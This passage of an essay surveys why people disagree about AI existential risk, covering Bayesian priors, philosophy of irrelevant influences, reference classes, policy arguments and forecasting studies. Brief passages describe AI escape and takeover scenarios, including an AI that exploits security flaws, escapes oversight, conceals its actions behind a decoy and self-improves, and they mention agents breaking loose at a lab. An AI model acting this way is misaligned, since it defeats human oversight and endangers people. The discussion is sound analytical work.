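Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that this explanation assumes more than it appears to. In a standard Bayesian model, everyone knows everyone else's prior for certain, so nobody can wonder how they got their own or what it might have been instead. Hanson therefore adds an imaginary earlier stage at which people do not yet know which priors they will get. A person's beliefs at that stage, called their pre-prior, give a probability to every combination of how the world is and which prior each person gets.

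He then proposes a condition that he calls pre-rationality:

pre-prior probability of an event, given who received which prior = probability of that event under the person's own prior

A person's prior should be the one they would reach by treating the fact that they were given that prior as evidence.

Suppose the twins now have the same information, and the lottery gave one a prior of 50% and the other a prior of 1%.

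1. Maya believes that the lottery had nothing to do with AI. In her pre-prior, a catastrophe is therefore just as probable if she gets 50% and Leo gets 1% as it is if they get the reverse. Call that probability *x*.
2. In the case where she gets 50%, pre-rationality requires *x* to be 50%.
3. In the case where she gets 1%, pre-rationality requires *x* to be 1%.
4. No number is both, so Maya cannot be pre-rational, believe that the lottery was unrelated to AI, and accept that it gave the twins different priors.

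Maya could avoid this conclusion by claiming that the lottery was more likely to give her the high prior if a catastrophe really was more likely. She would also have to believe that Leo's prior carries no information about AI beyond what hers already does. Leo would have to believe the same with the roles reversed. Hanson describes this as each person thinking that "my prior had special origins". His example is a pair of astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Neither can believe that their priors were just as likely to have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe.

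Hanson thinks that ordinary explanations of belief rarely support such a claim. If genes influence optimism, then under Mendel's rules siblings have the same chance of inheriting the optimistic gene, whether or not optimism is justified. He says much the same of culture. Some children may be better at telling which of the beliefs of the adults around them are true, but he counts that as a difference in information, to which Aumann's theorem would apply.

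The argument implies that the twins' priors should be equal but doesn't determine their shared value. Both could be 50%, 1% or any other number, and nothing in the theorem favors the average. Maya and Leo have an obvious prior to return to, since both were at 10% before the lottery, but someone who has been a pessimist from birth has no earlier prior to restore. Hanson's most persuasive illustration also involves an earlier prior. In it, someone has just put a probe into your brain and randomly changed your prior. You would want to undo the change, but you would be judging it by the prior you had before.

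*Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a case in which there is no earlier prior to return to. A drunk programmer designs an AI whose prior includes a setting for optimism. At -100 the AI expects world-ending danger everywhere, and at +100 it expects heaven. Once the AI learns about the programmer, it has reason to think the setting is arbitrary, but it will judge any replacement using the setting it already has. Hanson's condition can show that a prior is inconsistent with a belief about its origin, but there is more than one way to remove that inconsistency.

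A person might also reject the condition itself, because the earlier stage never existed and it is not obvious that a real prior has to match beliefs that nobody held. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls the argument "not clearly right", though worth careful thought. The argument is hardest to dismiss for someone like Maya, who already believes she got her prior by chance and so needs to explain why a prior acquired that way should be a good one.

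### Irrelevant influences on belief

Philosophers have debated the same problem without assuming that people are Bayesians. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a harmless case. He believes his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. The lottery, by contrast, helped cause Maya's belief but is no reason to hold it.

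The standard example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements that depend on facts about the world, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that he might accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

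White argues that the origin of such a belief does not by itself undermine it, but that Cohen should be troubled that equally able philosophers disagree with him. On this view, Maya should give Leo's opinion whatever weight it deserves, and the lottery is no reason to give it more.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) argues that an influence on a belief can be worrying even when nobody disagrees with the belief. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into believing the same thing, nobody would disagree, but a person who found out about the brainwashing would have good reason to doubt the belief. She proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that does not depend on the belief in question or on the arguments for it.

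Vavova's main example is an experiment in which subjects read data about pet therapy and become convinced that it works. They then learn that the experimenters used hidden images to make half of them read the data that way. A subject can't argue that she must be in the uninfluenced half because pet therapy does work, since that relies on the judgment in doubt. The experimenter may keep trusting her own reading of the data, because she has no evidence that anyone has influenced her. Vavova thinks the mere possibility of error is not enough reason to revise a belief. Requiring people to prove their reliability first would cast doubt on almost everything, which is one of White's complaints about such principles.

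By this standard, Maya can't use the claim that AI is dangerous as evidence that she was lucky in the lottery. She has to judge the two groups without relying on the arguments about AI. If they then seem equally good places to learn about the subject, the gap between 50% and 1% suggests that at least one of them distorts its members' judgment, and it could be hers. Vavova thinks Cohen was in roughly this position, because he regarded Oxford and Harvard as equals, and that he should have become less confident.

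Maya might instead find an independent reason to trust one group more. Vavova imagines that Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction was extremely charismatic and Oxford's leading defender was dull, so Harvard students were more likely to have been swayed by charm. Maya might discover that Leo's friends had never read a serious argument for AI risk, or that her own friends admired whoever gave the most alarming estimate.

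Vavova gives no formula for how far to revise, since it depends on the details. Bayes' rule can supply one for the twins. Suppose that a person free of social pressure would find the arguments for AI risk convincing 90% of the time if a catastrophe were coming, and 10% of the time if not. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 9, which is why Maya went from 10% to 50%, and being unconvinced has a ratio of 1/9. Now suppose there was some chance that each twin's friends would have determined what that twin concluded, whether or not a catastrophe was coming.

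| Chance that friends would have settled it | Maya, convinced | Leo, unconvinced |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1% |
| 30% | 22% | 4% |
| 50% | 16% | 6% |
| 70% | 13% | 8% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Even a 30% chance cuts Maya's estimate by more than half. But learning about the influence only moves her back toward her estimate before she heard the arguments. In the table, discounting her friends completely leaves her at 10%, and the same correction raises Leo's estimate. Critics who attribute someone's fear of AI to their friends often go further and treat that explanation as evidence that the fear is unfounded.

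The table treats each twin's reaction to the arguments as the only evidence available. If Maya can check some of the arguments without relying on her friends, she can count those as evidence again. She also has to know roughly how strong the influence was, and psychologists have found reasons to doubt that people can tell.

Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases" in which learning what influenced a belief is cause for worry but does not justify giving the belief up. The person then has reason to address the worry. Maya, for example, could spend a few months studying the best skeptical arguments before deciding whether to change her estimate.

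### Whether evidence permits only one rational response

Some philosophers, including White, hold that any body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to a claim. This view is called uniqueness, and its denial is permissivism. If uniqueness is true and the twins have the same evidence, at least one of them has responded to it badly, and the lottery gives each a reason to suspect their own response. If permissivism is true, both might be rational.

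Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) defends permissivism, the view that people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Paleontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems harsh to call most of them irrational. The opposing view, uniqueness, also implies that there is an exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that someone must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black.

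A defender of uniqueness can answer that people rarely share all their evidence, because everyone has had a different life. Schoenfield finds this implausible as an account of disagreements about why the dinosaurs died out, since knowing the layout of grocery stores in Ohio doesn't help explain an extinction. The answer is more plausible for AI, because someone's experience of how companies behave or how software fails does bear on the risk. People who disagree about AI may therefore often have different evidence.

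In White's best-known argument against permissivism, one pill would make you believe a claim and another would make you disbelieve it. White argues that if the evidence makes both attitudes rational, taking a pill at random should be as good a way of finding the truth as studying the evidence, which is absurd. Schoenfield replies that what is rational for a person depends on their standards for weighing evidence, which for a Bayesian are their priors. People regard their own standards as the most likely to lead to the truth, so they have reason to refuse a pill that might replace those standards or produce a belief that conflicts with them.

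Schoenfield then distinguishes two worries about a belief's origin, that the belief may be irrational and that it may be false. If an evil teacher may have slipped you a drug that ruins your logic, you should doubt your answer to a logic problem, and either worry could explain why. Schoenfield thinks the difference matters. Someone whose religious community gave them rational standards that support belief in God has no reason to think their belief irrational, even if another community would have made them an equally rational atheist. But judged from outside both sets of standards, the belief has a significant chance of being false.

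Schoenfield argues that only the risk of irrationality should count as a reason to revise a belief. She imagines a perfectly rational person who sits alone in a cave, considers the arguments about God and becomes a believer. Although no community has influenced him, he would have no ground for expecting his conclusion to be true if he set his own reasoning aside, because he knows that the evidence permits either conclusion. Under a rule based on the risk of falsehood, he would have to give up his belief. Whatever a belief's origin, that rule would altogether exclude permissivism, the view that the same evidence can rationally permit different beliefs.

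On Schoenfield's view, Maya could keep her 50% as long as it is one of the estimates the evidence permits. But Schoenfield is less sure about beliefs people acquire later in life. Early beliefs help shape the rest of a person's outlook and so tend to fit with it. A belief picked up in graduate school may conflict with standards the person already had, which would make it irrational by those standards. She places Cohen's case among these later beliefs, and Maya's belongs there too. Schoenfield's defense would apply more strongly to a background assumption from childhood, such as a conviction that the world changes slowly.

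Schoenfield accepts an odd consequence of her position. Before moving in, Maya might have known that four years with her new neighbors would rationally bring her to 50%. Schoenfield holds that Maya shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance, because her future self will weigh evidence by different standards. But once Maya has those standards, she need not worry about how she got them. Dorst points out that under standard Bayesian theory, a predictable shift like this is irrational even if people's standards differ.

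Vavova thinks that permissivism offers less protection than it seems to. People can violate their own standards, and an irrelevant influence may be a sign that they have. A belief can also be rational but false, which matters for AI risk because people use their estimates to decide what to do. If the twins had to choose together whether to support a pause in AI development, learning that 50% and 1% were both rational would not help them much. The cave example is also less awkward for probabilities than for outright belief. A person who learns that rational people could land anywhere between 1% and 50% might move toward the middle of that range without abandoning a conviction.

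### Correcting a prior without a neutral standpoint

Maya can't judge her prior without making assumptions. One reader of the StarCraft essay pointed out that people evaluate evidence with a critical sense shaped by earlier evidence, and so on back to the brain they were born with. Schoenfield similarly argues that nobody can justify all of their standards of reasoning without relying on some of them, and that believers in uniqueness are no better placed to do so than permissivists.

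Vavova considers an extreme case in which everything Cohen believes rests on his belief in the distinction he learned at Oxford. If he set that belief aside, he would have nothing left to assess it with. Her principle does not require him to revise it, because he can have no independent reason to think he is mistaken.

Opinions about AI risk are seldom at the bottom of such a pyramid, so Maya can set hers aside and still use what she knows about groups, evidence and forecasting. She can check how her friends' past predictions turned out, or ask whether they would still have respected a member who concluded that the risk was tiny. She will be judging herself, but *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* (Christensen, 2018) notes that people often have no choice. Deferring to an outside expert would not avoid this, since she would have to choose the expert.

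A general background assumption, such as that the world changes slowly, is harder for her to set aside because it also affects how she reads the evidence. She can still test parts of it while holding her other beliefs fixed, for example by checking how quickly particular technologies spread. Another reader objected to treating such assumptions as "stuck". That reader argued that someone who thinks the evidence fits two worldviews equally well has little reason to fund one side's charity over the other's, and that calling their prior stuck only repeats that they won't change their mind.

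The twins' case is simpler than most because a lottery chose their friends. MathiasKB remembers defending human bioenhancement in seventh grade, and finds it suspicious that the writers who later seemed most convincing were the ones who shared that view. Many people who worry about AI, and many who don't, may likewise have chosen their circle because it fit what they already believed. If so, correcting for the circle's influence would leave their original inclination unchanged, and they would have to look for its source much earlier in their lives.

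## The starting assumptions in published arguments about AI risk

People who publish arguments about AI rarely state their background assumptions, but they leave signs of them in what they compare AI to, what they ask opponents to prove, and which steps they treat as obvious. Five common assumptions concern which past cases AI resembles, whether danger or safety needs proving, how far to trust long theoretical arguments, whether more things must happen for catastrophe or for safety, and how well institutions respond to danger.

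### The reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate the probability of a new one. In a 2023 blog post, Alexander gave an example of how much the estimate depends on the choice of class. People have made about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture and none of them killed everyone, so the rate for inventions is about 0%. But by his rough count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, so the rate for that class is about 100%.

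Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analyze a podcast interview in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compared AI to the turbojet. Engineers refined jet engines over decades without first working out a general theory of how to make them safe, and the better engines were also the safer ones. LeCun added that new technologies have always prompted countermeasures. This reference class is large and well documented, but engineers learned from engines that failed, and Roman Yampolskiy argued on the same podcast that existential risks allow no second chance. There might also be less time to adapt. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, while those who expect superintelligence think it would transform the world very soon after it arrived.

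Even if AI should be compared with other inventions, their clean record doesn't justify putting the risk from AI at zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives 1/(n + 2) after n cases without it. After a hundred harmless inventions, the estimate is about 1%. It would be far smaller if we counted every patented device, and far larger if we counted only inventions that can act on their own. The rule also assumes a prior in which every possible underlying rate is equally likely.

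Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think of AI as closer to a more intelligent species. Humans decide what happens to gorillas because humans are smarter, not stronger. With Bensinger and colleagues, they argue that nothing will stop AI at the human level, and cite the board game Go, where in about a year AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Pinker objects that intelligence is not a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to machines. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Pinker describes any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that mental abilities tend to rise and fall together in humans, rats and other primates, and that AI models that translate better also write better sonnets and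 make better forecasts.

That reply covers what AI could do but leaves out what it would want. LeCun argues that the desire to dominate evolved in social species and that nobody has much reason to build it into a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that an AI have goals that conflict with human survival, whether or not it wants to dominate. The comparison with species is therefore least reliable for predicting an AI's motives, and they have to argue separately that training is likely to produce such goals.

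Pinker also compares warnings about AI with earlier predictions of doom. His book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) recalled the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. He opened his November 2026 essay with the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and set it beside Tom Lehrer's 1959 comic song about nuclear war. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have been wrong every time, which is a reason to distrust gripping predictions. But some disasters don't happen because people heed the warning, and a simple tally of failed predictions would count those warnings as mistakes. In the 1970s, for example, scientists warned that gases in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases, and the layer is recovering.

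In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson compared the arrival of advanced AI to the beginnings of farming and industry. Economic growth sped up greatly after each, but the gains spread among many people and no single inventor took over the world. Yudkowsky thought that a machine able to improve its own intelligence had no precedent in economic history. If he is right, these earlier transitions offer little guidance.

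### Whether danger or safety needs proving

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Chilson, 2026) calls the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen has appealed to the same principle. Both in effect start with a near-zero probability of AI catastrophe and expect others to provide the evidence for raising it. The principle works well for most dramatic claims, since anyone can invent a frightening story and few such stories come true.

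In his 2023 post, Alexander criticized a related argument, that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do, which he called the safe uncertainty fallacy. Someone with no idea what AI will do might start with a 50% probability of catastrophe, following the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that nothing distinguishes. But that probability depends on how the possibilities are divided, and it falls to 10% if they are catastrophe and nine different ways of surviving. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Alexander was criticizing, replied in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023) that Alexander had misrepresented him and had ignored historical reasoning and Knightian uncertainty, the kind to which people cannot attach probabilities.

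The two sides also disagree about which claim is the extraordinary one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They think the extraordinary claim is that people could make something far more intelligent than themselves, with little understanding of how it works, and remain in charge. Yampolskiy sets a higher standard, a guarantee of permanent safety, which he compares to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or longer. No technology has met that standard, and failing to meet it does not make disaster likely. Airlines, for example, cannot guarantee that their planes will never crash, but crashes are rare.

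Part of this dispute is about what to do rather than what to believe. In 2001, Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a toll bridge: a cautious revenue estimate assumes that half as many vehicles as expected will cross, while a cautious engineer plans for ten times as many, most of them heavy trucks. Similarly, someone who thinks AI catastrophe is unlikely could still want developers to show that their systems are safe.

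### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about policy

The 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most detailed case for putting the burden of proof on people worried about AI risk. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a probability must be able to explain it to the public. They see only three ways for a forecaster to justify a probability to a skeptic.

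1. **Induction from past cases.** A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. No reference class is ever uniquely correct, but some are much better than others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no exact precedent in 2015, still resembled failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties and forced changes of currency. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.
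2. **Deduction from a theory.** Sherlock Holmes could give odds of exactly two in three because he knew how the suspect was searching for a jewel. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive from the number of computations in a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumptions behind this tenuous, and it doesn't address loss of control anyway.
3. **The forecaster's own judgment.** A forecaster might say that people should trust a number because earlier forecasts turned out well. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record on elections would not make anyone believe a forecaster who predicted an alien landing.

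They add a mathematical argument that track records cannot reveal a habit of overestimating the probability of rare events. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too, but never gives a figure below 1%. F is more accurate, but they calculate that a 95% chance of detecting the difference would require on the order of a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score, or about a trillion using the Brier score. Both are common measures of accuracy.

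Those figures assume that F and G forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both answer the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions are enough under the logarithmic score. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. The habit can therefore be detected, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor write. But passing such a test would show skill with ordinary rare events, and they could still ask why that skill should extend to human extinction, so their argument depends mainly on their objection about reference classes.

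They also give reasons to expect forecasts of AI risk to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Another reason is less convincing. Anyone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, so they suggest that unsure forecasters will report the high end of their range. But they note in a footnote that the best strategy is to report the mean. Someone torn equally between 0.01% and 2% should report about 1%, which is also the probability that person ought to believe, so the scoring rule doesn't inflate the forecast.

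Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine why forecasts might be too low. They explain that people use high estimates, not low ones, to argue for limits on freedom, so people who hold high estimates have to justify them. They want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk levels, including negligible ones, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. Englander, a reader of the essay, asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if forecasts about AI are so unreliable, and why policies should not also have to work if the risk is high. The first question is hard to answer because the claim that restrictions increase existential risk has no better reference class or theory behind it than the forecasts Narayanan and Kapoor criticize.

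The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismissed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian ideas. This criticism doesn't apply to their argument, because they accept that people can give probabilities to unique events and object only to governments relying on p(doom) estimates. Pinker is more dismissive of the numbers themselves, describing them as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, 2026).

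### Cotra's partial agreement

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who is very worried about existential risk from AI, has more sympathy for the essay than most people who share her concern. In *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026), she compares science to a court. A judge makes the jury ignore rumors about the defendant, even though a rumor can be good Bayesian evidence, and scientists similarly refuse to count many arguments that might be correct. This makes science slower than an ideal reasoner, but it builds up facts backed by evidence strong enough that people can accept them whatever their priors. She expects that loosening the link between science and policy would lead to vaccine bans more often than to careful AI regulation.

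She still strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk itself, and thinks that these cautious norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed". Her example of a correct speculation is Svante Arrhenius's 1896 estimate of how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. Scientists took about eighty more years to reach a consensus. AI changes much faster than that. In 2025 the research group METR published a randomized trial in which AI tools seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to repeat it with tools from later that year, the design stopped working because programmers dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

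Cotra separates what a person should believe from what a government should act on, so someone with a high p(doom) could accept much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. She differs from them in thinking that waiting for evidence could itself be fatal. She hopes that scientists will reach a consensus strong enough to justify serious technical standards in time, since AI also speeds up research and there are many dangerous behaviors to study. Her essay gives no figure for how likely this is, and a reader asked about it. Her hope depends on informative evidence arriving before the danger, and evidence about much more capable systems may come last.

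### Trust in long theoretical arguments

Pinker has long distrusted the way people reach high estimates of AI risk. He complained that they reason abstractly from a few premises and keep bringing in doubtful new ones (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a related complaint in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They have a stake in the matter, since critics say the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. The best reason to distrust such reasoning is that a small error at any step can ruin the conclusion, and examining the reasoning alone won't reveal the error.

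Yudkowsky and Soares rely on theory because they think the decisive test can happen only once. If a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, people have to work out the danger before they can observe it. A reader of the Mechanize essay likewise objected to deciding in advance that only empirical evidence counts. Arrhenius is a good example of theory succeeding, although he was picked out afterwards from many speculations, most of them forgotten. He also worked from measurements of how gases absorb heat, and nobody has comparable measurements of how goals develop in machines more capable than today's.

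Long arguments can become shorter as events settle some of their steps. Cotra recalls that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a human approving each action, all of which companies now do. In Yudkowsky's account of how an AI might escape, as Koçak and colleagues summarize it, a system finds security flaws and gets out onto the internet. It then reaches a computer cluster with less oversight, improves itself and kills everyone. The agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in July 2026 are evidence about the early steps but much weaker evidence about the last one, so a skeptic can accept that evidence and still reject the conclusion.

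### Whether catastrophe or safety needs more to happen

In 2023 Hanson listed what would have to happen for an AI to improve itself out of human control. A system assigned to improve itself would have to find an unusually powerful method that worked on a wide range of tasks and kept working as the system grew. Its owners would have to miss what was happening or fail to stop it. The system would also have to end up with goals very different from theirs. Hanson thought several of these conditions were unlikely, and that all of them occurring together was much less likely still.

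Soares argued in 2022 that for AI to go well, the world has to be in a state where people can use it well, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organization that builds the system has to be competent enough to apply the solution. Failure at any one of these could be enough for disaster.

A multi-step estimate of AI risk depends on whether people list the steps to disaster or the steps to safety, which they have to decide before putting a number on each step. If catastrophe needs five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. If safety needs five independent successes, each with a 90% chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 41%. The steps are also seldom independent, because a company careless enough to miss one warning sign is more likely to miss the next.

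Hanson's list describes one route to catastrophe, in which a single system suddenly pulls ahead. It is less relevant to a gradual loss of control involving many systems. Pinker's use of the *AI 2027* passage has a similar weakness. A story with a dozen biological weapons and a chemical trigger is very unlikely to come true in every detail, but the claim that AI will kill everyone by some means is more probable than any single story about how. On Soares's list, each requirement is something people must get right in advance. LeCun expects several companies to have comparable systems, so that people could use well-behaved AIs against any that went wrong. If that is possible, people might be able to recover from a failure.

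### How institutions respond to danger

Any p(doom) estimate includes a guess about how people will react to the danger. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids by assuming nobody would try to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of making products people want.

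LeCun places considerable trust in institutions. He expects developers to build systems about as smart as a cat first and to add guardrails as they go. Their commercial interest in AI that does what users want is a good reason to expect some of this. But that interest protects less against a fault that stays hidden until it does great harm, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, where the escaping AI conceals what it has done and leaves a decoy behind.

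Yudkowsky and Soares write that the speed of AI progress has caught governments and voters "flat-footed". They still think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe, so they doubt that institutions will act in time more than they doubt that they could succeed. Cowen also doubted in 2023 that governments would stop AI, but he drew a different conclusion. He wrote that development was "happening anyway" and raised the prospect of China moving ahead. A low opinion of institutions can thus support either a desperate effort to change what they are doing or a decision to work with it.

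People who disagree about institutions can still support the same policies. Robbins observes that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, although Alexander thinks human extinction is much more likely than Pinker does. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called most scenarios of AI doom preposterous.

### A language-model study of podcast arguments

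Examples like these depend on who chooses them. To be more systematic, Koçak and colleagues analyzed 491 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026. They posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI and broke it down into conclusions and premises. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their outputs and produced the final version. The models sorted the premises into five types and added premises that guests had left unstated.

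Of 1,943 conclusions about AI, 209 concerned existential risk. Of those, 87 were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and the rest were neutral. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one by a different guest, and the models classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. The models then looked for the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a root if it would remain after the two guests settled their other differences.

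| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root clashes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Guests disagreed about causes and forecasts more often than the mix of premises would predict, and about facts and values less often. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regarded extinction as unacceptable. The models traced their disagreement to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether good AIs could undo the damage from bad ones, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. The last is a disagreement about the reference class. Values seemed to matter more when guests discussed AI companions, though that sample was too small to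 be sure. In long debates where forecasters could question each other, disagreements also seemed to come more from differences in worldview than in morals.

This pattern is consistent with the idea that people share most of the facts but interpret them through different background assumptions. It doesn't establish that idea, because guests could also disagree about causes if one of them had overlooked an argument. The researchers hope that research will settle the causal disputes, but the pattern doesn't show that it will. Research can settle them only if the two sides predict different results.

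The study also has technical limits. Two doctoral students checked 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check how the models sorted clashes into types. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the models had inferred. One host chose all the guests. The 9,182 pairs came from only 193 conclusions, so many pairs shared a conclusion. The researchers allowed for this overlap and still estimated that the share of causal clashes was 6 to 17 percentage points higher than expected (95% interval).

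A more serious problem for research on priors is that the study's five types of disagreement do not include disputes about what counts as evidence. The models identified the root disagreement between Andreessen and Yudkowsky as whether arguments for existential risk can be tested, and classified it as factual. When the models labeled such a dispute "epistemic", the researchers reclassified it as a value judgment. The researchers acknowledge this gap, and because of it their percentages do not show how much of the disagreement comes from different standards of proof or different degrees of trust in theory.

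### Stated reasons and the causes of belief

Koçak and colleagues caution that the reasons people give in public may differ from those that led them to an opinion. Speakers choose reasons that will persuade an audience, and may think of some only after making up their minds. Pessimistic conclusions on the podcast rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47. The researchers suggest that pessimists may have felt obliged to argue at greater length. If so, the number of reasons guests gave depended partly on how they expected listeners to react.

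If a belief survives when the reason given for it fails, that reason may not have caused the belief. Alexander accuses Pinker of doubting in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would become much more capable. In 2023, Pinker noted that a model could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Later models improved greatly, but Pinker remained skeptical of AI doom. His examples may have had little to do with his skepticism, or he may have meant them only to illustrate a broader view of intelligence. The same question arises for people who worry about AI risk. Cotra recalls that much speculative writing of ten or fifteen years ago imagined superintelligence arriving without warning. AI has instead advanced in public view, and she is still worried. She may have had other reasons all along, or found new ones since.

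Nobody can tell these possibilities apart by reading the essays more closely. It would help to ask each writer, before the results come in, which findings would change their estimate and by how much.

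## What happened when opposed forecasters debated AI risk

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, gave 22 people with opposed views on AI risk eight weeks to debate each other. It also asked them which events would change their estimates and by how much. The project followed a larger 2022 tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters had failed to persuade each other about AI.

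### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments on short-range questions. The others were mostly experts on particular dangers, such as AI, nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

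*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the median estimates for AI by 2100. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every cause of extinction, but the difference was much larger for AI than for the others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion.

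The two groups were often much closer on near-term questions. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

Some readers doubted that the participants had given each other's arguments a fair hearing. Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the case for AI risk before and couldn't absorb it in a few months while also discussing a dozen other topics. One participant who was worried about AI admitted being unprepared for intelligent people who thought recent progress was mostly hype. If a lack of engagement was the problem, a longer and better organized debate should have brought the two sides closer.

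### The 2023 debate

The institute set up the second project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's position fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two experts), who had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1%. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended or approved them.

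The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years. A future in which AI took control but left many people alive would not count.

Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Participants argued on an online forum and had a video call with a member of the other group every two weeks. On each call, the two summarized each other's views, then looked for questions that might settle their disagreement.

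The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explains little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how seriously governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Although the skeptics' median rose, their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

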